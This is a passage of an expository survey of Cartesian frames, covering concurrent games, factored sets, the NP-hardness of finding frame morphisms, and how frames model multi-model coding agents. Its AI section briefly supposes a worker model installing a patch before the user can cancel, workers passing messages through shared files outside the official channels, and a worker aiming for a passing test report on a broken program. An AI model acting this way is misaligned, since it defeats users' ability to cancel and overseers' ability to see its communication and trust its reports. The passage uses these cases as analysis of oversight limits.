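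In *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations*, Paquet and Winskel (2026) encounter a general form of this gap when they translate strategies into profunctors, which are roughly tables whose entries are sets. Composing two strategies means letting them interact, which is more constrained than composing two profunctors, so the translation preserves composition in only one direction.

The 3 × 3 table also has no row for "do *a* only if *b* doesn't happen", because Player can wait for an event but not for its absence. If we delete the last column, so that Opponent never waits, we get the table of the umbrella agent who lost one policy and could therefore no longer observe rain. To restore that policy, we need to add an event that signals dry weather, so that Opponent chooses between "rain" and "sun". Garrabrant's definition of an observable property treats the property and its opposite alike,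 so it doesn't distinguish between receiving a signal and receiving none.

In concurrent games, having a winning strategy for a property is close to having a row that ensures it. *Concurrent Games over Relational Structures* (2024) defines a winning condition as a set of states, and Player's strategy wins if play is in that set whenever only Opponent could still move.

### Composing strategies

Composing strategies also helps with moving the boundary between agent and environment. *Making Concurrency Functional* (2022) describes how to compose a strategy that connects games A and B with one that connects B and C. The two strategies play against each other in B, where a Player move for one is an Opponent move for the other. Hiding the moves in B then leaves a single strategy that connects A and C, so the two agents can be treated as one.

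The tensor of two Cartesian frames also forms a team, but it may include spurious columns. Composing two strategies gives a definite result because the strategies specify which moves the members exchange and what must happen before each move. A table that contains only final outcomes lacks this information.

Concurrent games account for order better than frames do, but someone has to specify the events, their owners and the rules about their order before play begins. This assumes much of what Garrabrant wanted to derive from the table. Concurrent games seem most useful when the modeller already knows the interface, as with a drinks machine or a network protocol.

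### A connective for "before"

One could also try to add order to the operations on Chu spaces. Linear logic's tensor and par don't order the two things they combine. BV, an extension of linear logic, adds a connective for "P before Q". In BV's physical interpretation, tensor forbids communication between two agents, par allows it both ways, and "before" allows it in one direction only. A BV-category is a mathematical setting with all three connectives. Hefford and Wilson (2025) prove in *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* that the Chu construction produces BV-categories from suitable settings that already have a simpler form of sequencing.

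For ordinary tables, their formula is short. If C has entries r(a, e) and D has entries s(b, f), then "C before D" has a row for each pair (a, b), a column for each pair (e, f), and the entry

r(a, e) · s(b, f).

The dot multiplies two values, and it must be associative and have a unit. If the values are stretches of history, the dot can mean "followed by", with the empty history as the unit. Exchanging rows and columns turns "C before D" into "the dual of C before the dual of D", so duality preserves the order.

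Let C be the 2 × 2 umbrella table for Monday and D the same table for Tuesday. "C before D" has four rows, four columns and entries such as "umbrella, rain, then no umbrella, sun". An agent that remembers Monday's weather has eight policies, because it has two choices on Monday and four rules for choosing on Tuesday given Monday's weather. The connective includes only the four policies that ignore the weather, so it orders the days without letting the agent use what it observes between its choices.

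This is because the only sequencing available here for plain sets is ordinary pairing. The result is also slightly weaker in this case, because a full BV-category of ordinary tables would need a K with only one value, which would make every table trivial. Hefford and Wilson apply their theorem to richer Chu spaces, which pair an intervention (what an agent can do in a laboratory) with a context (the spacetime around it). This is very close to a Cartesian frame. The interventions have inputs and outputs, so one agent's output can feed into the next agent's input. The Chu construction can therefore represent a useful notion of "before", but only for agents whose inputs and outputs are already part of the model.

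### The assumed split between agent and environment

Garrabrant himself says in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. In his interview with Filan, he traces the problem to the function from A × E to W. A function is a relation that gives each pair exactly one world, and one can check whether a given relation does this. The theory has no such condition for the product A × E. It assumes that the possibilities split into an agent's part and an environment's part that can vary independently, and Garrabrant wanted to derive that split too.

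His response was the finite factored set, which is a finite set of possibilities written as a product. A factor is a partition of the set into more than one part, which one can think of as a question with several possible answers. A factorization is a set of factors such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility.

The four worlds of the two-event example show how this works. Consider three yes-or-no questions:

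- Did *a* happen?
- Did *b* happen?
- Do *a* and *b* match, meaning that both happened or neither did?

The answers to any two of these identify the world, and every combination of two answers is possible. That gives three factorizations. The single question "which of the four worlds is it?" gives a fourth, and there are no others.

The history of a question is the smallest set of factors needed to answer it. Garrabrant defines one question as before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is also larger. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

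| Factors | History of "did a happen?" | History of "did b happen?" | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a; b** | a | b | none: a and b are orthogonal |
| **a; match** | a | a, match | a strictly before b |
| **b; match** | b, match | b | b strictly before a |
| **which world** | which world | which world | neither strictly before the other |

With the factors "*a*" and "match", the environment chooses whether to copy the agent or do the opposite, and *b* is the result. These two options are columns in the 2 × 4 frame.

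### Inferring order from data

Probabilities can help choose between the factorizations. Suppose *a* happens 30% of the time and, whether or not it happens, *b* matches it 90% of the time. The probabilities are then 27% for both, 3% for *a* only, 7% for *b* only and 63% for neither. "Did *a* happen?" and "Do *a* and *b* match?" are independent of each other, but neither is independent of "Did *b* happen?" Garrabrant proves that orthogonality corresponds to independence in every probability distribution on a factored set, so this independence suggests that "*a*" and "match" are orthogonal.

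It follows that *a* came before *b*. Together, *b* and "match" determine whether *a* happened, so every factor in the history of *a* belongs to the history of *b* or of "match". None belongs to the history of "match", because *a* and "match" are orthogonal. The history of *a* is therefore contained in the history of *b*. By the same argument, so is the history of "match", and since that history isn't empty, the history of *b* is strictly larger than that of *a*.

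Pearl's method starts from variables that someone has already chosen. Given only *a* and *b*, it would find a correlation but no direction. Garrabrant gets a direction by also considering the variable "match", which *a* and *b* together determine.

The argument assumes that the independence in the data is not a coincidence. If all four worlds are equally likely, every pair of the three questions is independent, but no factored set can make all three pairs orthogonal. At least one of the independences must then be a coincidence, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

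### From frames to factored sets

A set of worlds may have too few factorizations to be useful. Adding a meteor world to the four umbrella worlds makes five, and a set with a prime number of elements can't be written as a product of smaller sets. Garrabrant therefore allows the factored set to be larger than the set of worlds, with a function that sends each of its elements to a world. A factored set with two factors and such a function is in effect a Cartesian frame. The meteor frame becomes a set of 12 elements, one for each pair of a row and a column, which the function sends to the five worlds.

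The three two-event frames now give the order directly, so counting policies is no longer necessary. In the 2 × 2 frame, *a* depends only on the row and *b* only on the column, so neither is before the other. In the 2 × 4 frame, *b* depends on both row and column, so *a* is strictly before *b*. The 4 × 2 frame reverses this order. The order still describes dependence rather than clock time.

Factored sets also help with a loop that makes agents hard to model. A Go player's prediction of the game affects the next move, which affects the game. If the prediction is a rough description of what will happen, it can't come after the full description, because anyone who can answer a detailed question can also answer a rougher version of it. Garrabrant told Filan that such loops often arise from confusing a detailed variable with a rough copy of it. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues,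 2024) develops the approach into an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs that covers several levels of description.

This answers the complaint about the product, since one can now look for evidence that the possibilities split into independent parts. But a factored set with two factors does not record which factor is the agent and which is the environment, and a factor could be the weather as easily as a person. Garrabrant said in the interview that he felt a little more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's plans, and that idea was harder to fit into a better theory of time. He tentatively hoped to find agents where two notions of time put events in different orders. For example, someone planning dinner drives to the store because of the meal, although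 the drive comes first.

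## The cost of computing with morphisms

So far, every frame has been small enough to compare by hand. For larger frames one would use a computer, and the running time depends on the kind of comparison. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be finite frames, and write |A| for the number of elements of A. Four tasks come up repeatedly:

| Task | Obvious method | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Check a proposed morphism from C to D** | compare two entries for each row of C and column of D | fast |
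| **Find a morphism from C to D** | try every way of sending C's rows to D's rows | NP-complete |
| **Decide whether C and D are equivalent** | merge duplicates, then try every way of matching the rows | as hard as graph isomorphism |
| **Decide whether C is a subagent of D** | look for a morphism through each column of C | NP-complete |

### What is easy once the table exists

Checking a proposed morphism (g, h) takes |A| · |F| comparisons, which is six for the driver whose two roads became three. For frames with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns it takes a million, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. If h isn't known, g alone determines the whole |A| × |F| grid, and a suitable h exists if every column of that grid is also a column of C.

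Several other questions about frames are easy to compute in the same sense. Sorting the rows and columns brings duplicates together, so merging them is quick. Checking whether a property is controllable takes one pass through the table. Checking whether it is observable takes longer, because every pair of options must have a third that combines them, but |A|³ · |E| steps are enough. For the umbrella agent that sees the weather, with four rows and two columns, that is 128 steps.

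Finding a morphism can take a long time because there are so many candidates. Each row of C could go to any row of D, so there are |B|^|A| possible functions g. The driver has 3² = 9, of which only one works. Another option is to search through the functions h, of which there are |E|^|F|, or 27 for the driver. If both frames have 20 rows and 20 columns, either search covers 20²⁰ candidates, or about 10²⁶. A computer that tested a billion per second would need more than three billion years to test them all.

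### NP-complete problems

A better method might avoid most of this work. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a solution that a fast method can check. Deciding whether there is a morphism from C to D is in NP, since checking a proposed morphism is fast.

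An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists suspect that no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had considered that result a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

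### From guest lists to morphisms

A morphism is a filled-in crossword, so research on crosswords applies to it. *On Computer Integrated Rationalized Crossword Puzzle Manufacturing*, by Engel, Holzer and colleagues, proves that filling a crossword from a given list of words is NP-complete. An older textbook credits this result to Lewis and Papadimitriou. The proof arranges words to act as wires and logic gates, so filling the puzzle amounts to making a logical formula true. But the puzzles in the proof have gaps and words of many lengths, while the grid for a morphism is a full rectangle in which every across word meets every down word, which might have made it easier to fill.

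*Filling Crosswords is Very Hard* (Gourvès, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem is hard even when every across word meets every down word and there are only two letters, which correspond to two worlds. The proof starts from independent set, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) has k points of which no two are joined.

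Suppose a host wants to invite guests who haven't quarrelled with each other. Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Dan. Let D be the table with a row for each person and a column for each quarrel, where 1 means that the person was involved:

| | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cat | Cat and Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Dan** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

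If there are two places at the table, let C have a row for each place. Its columns are all the ways a quarrel may involve the guests, which is to say at most one of them:

| | neither guest | first guest | second guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first place** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **second place** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A morphism from C to D assigns a person to each place. If Ann gets the first place and Cat the second, the grid is:

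| | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cat | Cat and Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first place: Ann** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **second place: Cat** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column of this grid is also a column of C, so this is a morphism. If Ben had the second place instead, the first column would contain two 1s. C has no such column, so that assignment fails. Giving both places to Ann fails for the same reason.

With three places, C has three rows and four columns, and people can be assigned to places in 4³ = 64 ways. None of these assignments gives a morphism, because any three of these people include two who have quarrelled.

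The same construction works for any graph in which every point has at least one line. This restriction is harmless because the host can always invite someone who has quarrelled with nobody. Gourvès and colleagues' version has extra squares between the words, where no words cross, and deleting these squares leaves the two tables above. Because the tables are not much larger than the graph, a fast method for finding morphisms would also solve independent set quickly. Finding a morphism is therefore NP-complete.

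Garrabrant said he knew of no efficient general method for this, and none exists unless P = NP. The proof also shows that the problem is hard even when the worlds differ in only one yes-or-no fact.

### A lower bound that lost its premise

Gourvès and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any method can improve on brute force. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the number of rows in C must stay in the exponent of the running time more or less as it is. ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Roughly, it holds that some satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true, take time exponential in the length of the formula.

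On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH, so this lower bound no longer has a valid premise. The NP-completeness proof doesn't use ETH, so it still holds. The same construction also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard, which is separate evidence that the exponent must grow with the number of rows in C.

The refutation doesn't make any actual search faster, either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm does only exhaustive search until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

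### Testing for a subagent

C is a subagent of D if the morphisms from C to D together cover every column of C. In the guest example, a single morphism covers every column except possibly "neither guest". Each invited guest has been in a quarrel that involved no other guest, so the column for that guest appears in the grid.

Adding a column of 0s to D, which represents a quarrel between two strangers, ensures that every grid has a column of 0s. C allows this column, so the same assignments of people to places still work, and any single morphism now covers all of C's columns. C is therefore a subagent of D exactly when the host can fill the table, so testing for subagents is at least as hard as the independent set problem.

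Deciding whether C is a subagent is in NP, because one can prove that it is by listing one morphism for each column of C. The list has at most |E| morphisms, and each is quick to check. So this problem is NP-complete too.

Someone who asks whether a department is a subagent of a company usually knows more than the two tables. An organisation chart may show which decisions the department makes, which ones the rest of the company makes, and how they combine into the company's options. Each choice the rest of the company could make then gives a morphism, which only needs to be checked. The problem is hard when someone has two tables and no idea how they are related, for example because a program produced them by observing a system from outside.

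### Testing for equivalence

Merging duplicates is quick, so most of the time spent testing for biextensional equivalence goes into finding the right relabelling. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match the rows of two spaces with 20 rows each.

The catalogue entry *Isomorphism of Vertex-Facet Incidences* covers a special case from geometry. A cube can be described by a table with eight rows for its corners, six columns for its faces, and a 1 wherever a corner lies on a face. Other solids, including higher-dimensional ones, have similar tables. Deciding whether two such tables differ only in the order of their rows and columns is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. No two corners lie on the same faces and no two faces have the same corners, so the tables have no duplicate rows or columns to merge,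 and the result holds for biextensional equivalence as well as for relabelling.

Testing whether two frames are the same up to relabelling is, in general, no harder than testing this for two graphs. One can turn a frame into a graph that has a point for each row, column and entry, with each entry joined to its row and column and marked with its world. Two frames are the same up to relabelling exactly when their graphs are.

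Graph isomorphism is a much easier problem than independent set. In 2015 László Babai found a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. So it is easier to decide whether two frames describe the same situation than whether one agent is at least as strong as the other. Equivalent frames must agree in everything, including how often each world occurs, so counting entries often reveals a mismatch early. Counting rules out much less when looking for a morphism, because a morphism can send several rows to one row and ignore many columns.

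### Tables too large to write down

All these running times are measured against the size of the tables, and the tables can be enormous. Suppose an agent sees n bits (n answers to yes-or-no questions) and then outputs one bit. There are 2ⁿ things it could see. A policy chooses an output for each of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies, and each is a row:

| Bits seen | Possible inputs | Policies |
|---|---|---|
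| **1** | 2 | 4 |
| **2** | 4 | 16 |
| **3** | 8 | 256 |
| **5** | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| **10** | 1,024 | 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The first line of this table describes the umbrella agent that sees the weather. Ten bits is slightly more than one typed character. Seeing the input repeatedly has the same effect as seeing more bits. If the umbrella agent looks at the weather every morning for a week and remembers it, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 128 = 254 situations in which it has to choose, and so 2^254 policies, or about 3 × 10⁷⁶. Nobody can read through a table that large even once, so even the tasks that needed little computation are now infeasible.

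Much of this growth comes from the strict definition of observability, which requires an option for every conditional policy. Including only the policies that a real machine could carry out would keep the table small, but then the machine observes very little. Suppose a machine's options are the programs that fit in its memory. If it fully observes n bits and has at least two distinguishable options for each input, it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) programs. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, which allows about 2^(8 billion) programs, so n can be at most 32. Under the strict definition, a machine with a gigabyte of memory can fully observe no more than four typed characters, although it could read and respond to a whole book.

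For any input of realistic length, almost all conditional policies are too complicated for any machine to store. This seems a better reason to relax the definition than the single missing umbrella policy, which was a pointless row the modeller forgot.

### Small cases and sums

Some searches stay manageable even when one of the tables is large. There are |B|^|A| candidates, so if C's agent has three options and D's has 1,000, there are a billion to check. Searching through h is also manageable when D's environment has few columns. Gourvès and colleagues also found faster methods for crosswords whose words rarely cross, but these don't help here because every across word in a morphism's grid crosses every down word.

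If C is a sum, one can also split the search, because the morphisms from its two parts to D are independent. Suppose an agent can take on either of two roles with ten options each, and D has 20 rows. Searching for both morphisms together means going through 20²⁰ candidates. Searching for them separately means going through 2 × 20¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹³, which a computer testing a billion per second would finish in under six hours. This works only if C has all the columns of the sum. If a modeller has deleted spurious columns, the columns chosen for the two parts must combine into one that remains, so the search can no longer be split.

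### Coarser worlds as a filter

Coarsening the world can shrink the tables, and it can also quickly show that no morphism exists. Coarsening preserves morphisms, so if there is no morphism between two frames over the coarser world, there is none over the detailed world.

For instance, recording only whether the driver arrives on time is enough to rule out a morphism from the driver's three roads back to the original two. This merges "early", "late" and "stuck" into one world, leaving two worlds instead of four. The toll road's row is now "not on time" in every kind of weather, so its row in the grid must be "not on time" throughout. That row would also have to match a row of the smaller table, but both of those contain "on time". There is therefore no morphism, the same result as with four worlds.

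The filter can rule out a morphism between the original frames, but it can't show that one exists. If we merge all the worlds into one, there are morphisms between any two nonempty frames, whether or not there were any between the originals. A coarse search isn't always fast either, since the guest problem was hard with only two worlds.

A coarse description can also hide something that matters for the decision. *Cartesian Frames* connects this to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People simplify a decision into a "small world" that they can think through, but the best act there may not be the best in the larger world. Frames can express how the two descriptions are related, but they don't guarantee that the same act is best in both.

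### Handing the search to a solver

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and people solve large NP-complete problems every day. Computational Complexity's blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up. The post's reason is that current tools often solve or approximate practical cases of satisfiability, route planning and similar problems. Engel and colleagues report, for example, that publishers' software often fills crosswords by backtracking (placing words one at a time and undoing the last choice when nothing fits), and that this performs reasonably well.

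A search for a morphism translates easily into a satisfiability problem. For the driver, the translation uses six yes-or-no variables of the form "g sends this old road to that road" and nine of the form "h sends this weather to that weather". Five conditions require g to send each old road somewhere and h to send each kind of weather somewhere. Another 40 forbid pairs of choices that would put different worlds in the same square. Two frames with 20 rows and 20 columns each give 800 variables and at most 160,000 forbidden pairs, a size that solvers can often handle. To test for a subagent, one runs the solver once for each column of C, adding the condition that h must use that column.

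How long it takes to search for a morphism depends on the frames. If every entry of two 20 × 20 tables is chosen by coin flip from two worlds, a backtracking search that abandons a partly filled grid as soon as part of a column fails to match C would, by a rough estimate, examine ten thousand such grids, compared with 10²⁶ candidates for brute force. It would almost always find that no morphism exists. But the frames people write are full of regular patterns, such as complete sets of conditional policies, which might make the search faster or slower than on random tables. Neither the worst case nor the random case shows how long the search would take on realistic frames, so finding out would require experiments.

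Settling for a partial solution is less promising. For crosswords in general, one can always get at least half of the best possible score by ignoring either all the down words or all the across words, whichever works better. Gourvès and colleagues show that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better fraction. A half-filled crossword is also of little use as a morphism, because it respects one side's options and disregards the other's.

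### Describing a frame without listing it

A frame with 2^1024 rows can have a short description, such as "all functions from ten bits to one bit". An agent with 100 independent switches has 2^100 options, but describing the switches one by one takes only 100 short lines.

Sometimes one can also describe a pair of maps briefly and prove that it is a morphism. Consider an agent that outputs a bit without seeing anything and another that first sees n bits. Let g send "output 0" to "output 0 whatever you see", and likewise for 1, and let h leave every input unchanged. In every square of the grid, both sides of the equation then give the same input and the same output. This two-line argument works for every n, whereas checking every entry is infeasible for n = 100.

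In general, though, a short description can make a problem harder for its size. Fenner (2014), in *The complexity of some regex crossword problems*, studies crosswords that replace the word lists with patterns, each of which may allow a huge number of words. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. Fenner also studies puzzles in which one pattern applies to all the rows. These are similar to the grid for a morphism, where all the across words come from one list.

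For frames described by programs, even checking a proposed morphism becomes difficult, because one has to know that two programs agree on every pair of inputs, and there may be far too many pairs to try. Random tests can detect frequent disagreements. If the programs disagree on 1% of the pairs, testing 500 randomly chosen pairs will reveal this with a probability of more than 99%. But random tests can't rule out a disagreement on one pair in a billion, and even one disagreement means that the proposed morphism is invalid.

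Proof checkers avoid this problem by working with arguments instead of tables. Cartesian frames have been formalised in one such program, HOL, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A theorem about all frames therefore covers the ones that are too large to list. HOL doesn't speed up the search for a morphism between two arbitrary tables, since someone still has to supply the morphism or a proof that none exists. It also can't verify that a table describes an agent accurately, because the rows, columns and worlds are part of its input.

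## How well the formalism fits AI systems

Many AI products of 2026 combine several language models, so there is more than one sensible place to draw the boundary. Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which starts several sub-agents at once to investigate or review something and then gathers their results. In this account, an agent has connections for tools, an operator, settings and usage reports, as well as its main input and output. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a boundary inside such products, between a model that learned to predict text and the engineered software that runs it and gives it tools. According to the paper, this split makes tools and oversight modular but creates a bottleneck for control.

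### One system, three boundaries

Suppose a user asks an AI system to fix a program. A planning model directs two worker models, and all three share the same files.

- The first worker writes a patch, which is sound or bad.
- The second worker is doing another job in the same folder, and may overwrite the patch or leave it alone.
- The planner submits the patch or drops it.
- The installation tool works or is down.
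- The user lets the job run or cancels it.

These five yes-or-no questions have 32 combinations of answers, but four worlds are enough for a coarse description. If the user cancels, the world is "cancelled", whatever the other parts of the system do. Otherwise, the program ends up "fixed" if a sound patch gets through, "worse" if a bad one does, and "unchanged" if something stops the patch. To keep the tables small, we assume that no part of the system reacts to what another part does.

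With the boundary around the first worker, there are two rows and 16 columns. Merging duplicates leaves three columns:

| First worker | patch gets through | something stops it | user cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **write a sound patch** | fixed | unchanged | cancelled |
| **write a bad patch** | worse | unchanged | cancelled |

With the boundary around all three models, the second worker and the planner move to the agent's side:

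| All three models | tool works | tool is down | user cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **submit a sound patch** | fixed | unchanged | cancelled |
| **submit a bad patch** | worse | unchanged | cancelled |
| **submit nothing** | unchanged | unchanged | cancelled |

Adding the tool leaves only the user outside:

| Models and tool | user lets it run | user cancels |
|---|---|---|
| **install a sound patch** | fixed | cancelled |
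| **install a bad patch** | worse | cancelled |
| **install nothing** | unchanged | cancelled |

Each step outward adds something the agent can ensure. The first worker can ensure that the program doesn't get worse. The three models can also ensure that nobody changes the program. The models and the tool together can ensure that the program gets fixed unless the user cancels. None of the three agents controls anything in the strict sense, because the user can always make the world "cancelled".

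The first worker is a multiplicative subagent of the three models, as a player is of a team. The three models are in turn a multiplicative subagent of the models and tool. In the second case, two morphisms together cover all the columns of the models' table. One sends each row to its counterpart and covers "tool works" and "user cancels". The other sends every row to "install nothing" and covers "tool is down". Neither relation holds in reverse.

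The first worker's table is also the models' table without the last row, so the worker is an additive subagent of the models as well. At this level of detail, one member of the team has the same table as the whole team once the team commits to always submitting a patch. To distinguish the two, a modeller has to add detail to the worlds, such as who wrote which file.

If the planner can inspect the patch before deciding, only the worker's table changes. It gains two columns, one in which only a sound patch gets through and one in which only a bad patch does. The two larger tables stay the same because the planner is already inside their boundaries.

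### A program that could not have done otherwise

The first table gives the worker two options, but a modeller might object that the worker, being a program, has none. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called temperature determines how much chance affects the pick. When the temperature is near zero, the same input almost always produces the same output.

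Suppose the worker always writes the same sound patch for this job. Its true table then seems to have only one row. Like a stone, the worker controls nothing and meets the definition of observing everything.

Sampling does not settle how many rows the worker has. If the random numbers belong to the environment, the worker still has one row, now with four columns, one for each world. If they belong to the agent, the worker has two rows again. Abel and colleagues note the same ambiguity in learning programs, where the boundary may or may not include the random number generator.

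Shah warned readers of his newsletter not to expect a result that shows "how to look at a neural net and find agents within it". In his account, a frame describes agency from the inside, once someone has decided to treat part of the world as making choices.

One way to still give the rows a meaning, suggested by Shah, is to treat a neural network as choosing its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. This suits a network before training, when many settings are still possible, but a trained network has only one setting.

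The other way is to count everything the surrounding software would accept. The row "write a bad patch" then means that the system would process a bad patch from any model in the worker's place. This suits an engineer who doesn't trust the model and wants to know the worst it could do. The table gives limits on any model in that position, but it doesn't show what this particular model will do. Many questions about safety only require such limits, so the objection seems less damaging here than it first appears. It remains serious for anyone who hoped to find out whether a given network is an agent.

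### Rare failures and near-equivalence

The tables contain no probabilities, so a worker that writes one bad patch in a million has the same table as one that writes a bad patch half the time.

This also makes equivalence all or nothing. Deleting the column "tool is down" from the models' table gives the table for the models and tool together. So if the tool never fails, including it in the boundary makes no difference. If it fails once in a million runs, the column has to stay, and the two frames are no more equivalent than if the tool failed half the time.

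One goal of *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* was to make inputs and outputs "more amenable to approximation", but biextensional equivalence doesn't achieve this for the installation tool.

Adding probabilities to the formalism would let an engineer treat a tool that fails once in a million runs as part of the models, knowing that no probability is off by more than one in a million. Suppose the tool fails with probability ε, independently of everything else. For a given option of the models, let p be the probability that some property holds if the tool works, and q the probability that it holds if the tool is down. The property holds with probability (1 − ε)p + εq with the real tool, and with probability p with a perfect tool. The difference is ε(q − p), which is never larger than ε in size.

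*Cartesian Frames* lists a probability measure over the environment's options among the missing pieces, since it is needed to state that an agent maximises expected utility. The paper's other open tasks are more mathematical. They include working out the structure of a frame's collection of subagents, rebuilding the theory on category theory alone, and making more use of the theory's link to linear logic.

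In 2021, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed generalised models, a more general formalism that does include probability. Each model consists of a set of features, a set of worlds described by those features, and a probability distribution over the worlds. Armstrong also showed how to treat Cartesian frames as generalised models. But assigning a probability to a complete world partly involves assigning one to what the agent does in it, so a modeller who wants to leave the agent's choice open has to leave part of the distribution unspecified.

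### Goals, learning and memory

The tables also don't show whether the worker is trying to write a sound patch. A commenter on Garrabrant's list of future directions hoped that frames could at least distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. For example, one worker may aim for a working program, and another for a passing test report. If the worlds include both the program and the report, a frame can show whether the worker can produce a passing report for a broken program. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, and we need other evidence to determine those.

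If a system learns something during a task and acts on it, a conditional policy can represent this, although a complete set of such policies quickly becomes too large to list. Training is harder to represent because a frame contains only the policies a system could follow, and training changes which one it does follow.

Current language models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long conversations need memory management. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) does this with a second process that monitors how full the model's memory is. When memory use passes a threshold, the process pauses the model, fetches the contents of its memory, has another model summarise them, puts the summary back and resumes the first model.

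The first model has no knowledge of the process. Waites triggered it after a single message and asked the model whether it had happened. The model answered no. The summary was in its memory, but the model described it as a briefing from the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line that counted the summaries so far, the same model answered correctly.

The boundary is hard to place here. If the second process is part of the environment, the environment can rewrite the agent's memory, which cannot happen to AIXI. If it is part of the agent, the agent includes something that its main model has no information about. A Cartesian frame can describe either arrangement but gives no reason to prefer one.

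Forgetting also affects what the agent can observe. Waites imagines a person who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The chatbot's summaries include the talk about sport but omit the gambling problem, so it may later offer betting tips. In a frame for the whole conversation, the person's remark is not observable, because no available policy makes the late answers depend on it, even though the early answers could take it into account. Waites's remedy is to pin the remark, so that every summary keeps it word for word. Pinning adds policies to the frame that make the late answers depend on the remark.

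### Options nobody listed

If the first worker discovers that it can install a sound patch itself before the user can cancel, its table gains a row with "fixed" in all three columns.

The worker is then no longer a subagent of the three models as their table stands. In the models' table, the column "user cancels" contains only "cancelled". A morphism from the worker's table would have to send this column back to a column of the worker's table that also contains only "cancelled". With the new row, the worker's table no longer has such a column, so there is no morphism. For the same reason, the worker isn't a subagent of the models and tool.

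Adding the same option to both larger tables restores the relations, but someone has to know about the option first. A proof that all of a worker's influence passes through the planner could therefore give false assurance, because it covers only the listed options. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for present systems, which are useful partly because they find ways to do things that nobody planned. Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting which commands the worker can run, so there are fewer options to overlook.

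### Checking the connections before a run

Waites takes the engineer's approach and describes only how models connect. In this language, called plumbing, each connection is a channel that carries one type of data, such as text or whole numbers. Four basic operations act on channels:

- "Copy" duplicates a stream of data.
- "Discard" throws it away.
- "Merge" interleaves two streams into one.
- "Barrier" waits for one item from each of two streams and pairs them.

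Two more operations transform or filter items. Processes can run one after another or in parallel, and any group of connected processes can serve as a single process in a larger system.

Before anything runs, a compiler checks that each output fits the input it feeds, and it can also detect some deadlocks. Without these checks, a badly connected group of models may use a lot of paid computing time before anyone notices the fault.

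Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that separating information between the members of a group can make the group reliable even if its members aren't. In one example, three models produce a letter of application. A composer writes a draft from the applicant's documents, and a checker compares the draft with those documents. A critic, which has no access to the documents, scores how compelling the draft is. Drafts that fail the check or score below 85 go back to the composer.

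The calculus can be used to check whether the parts fit together and which channels reach each of them. Like the theory of concurrent processes, it is about interaction and waiting and uses category theory, but its basic objects are channels instead of Chu spaces. It also allows parts to be regrouped under a new boundary, since a group of processes counts as a process.

The formalism's guarantees apply to the channels, not to what the models write in them. For instance, the checker's report to the critic includes a free-text commentary, in which the checker could quote the applicant's documents. Similarly, the two workers who share files could leave each other messages in them, regardless of which official channels the diagram shows.

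### Boundaries in the flow of information

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, looks for boundaries in how a system changes over time. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know its state, you can't learn anything more about one side by observing the other.

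Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera V are the inside, the active boundary A carries influence outward, the passive boundary P carries influence inward, and the environment E is everything else. Influence may also get in without passing through P. The amount that does so in one step is

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the viscera and active boundary at the next moment. This is the information that the environment gives about them beyond what V, A and P already give. It is zero for a perfect boundary and small for a good one. A similar quantity measures what leaks out. Critch also requires the inside and its boundary to make decisions that keep this arrangement going, which rules out many things that merely have a surface.

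For the first worker, V could be its memory and internal calculations, A the text it writes and P the text it receives. The memory manager's commands are ordinary input if P includes them, but a leak if P includes only the planner's messages. Unlike biextensional equivalence, the measure has degrees, so a tiny leak gets a small value.

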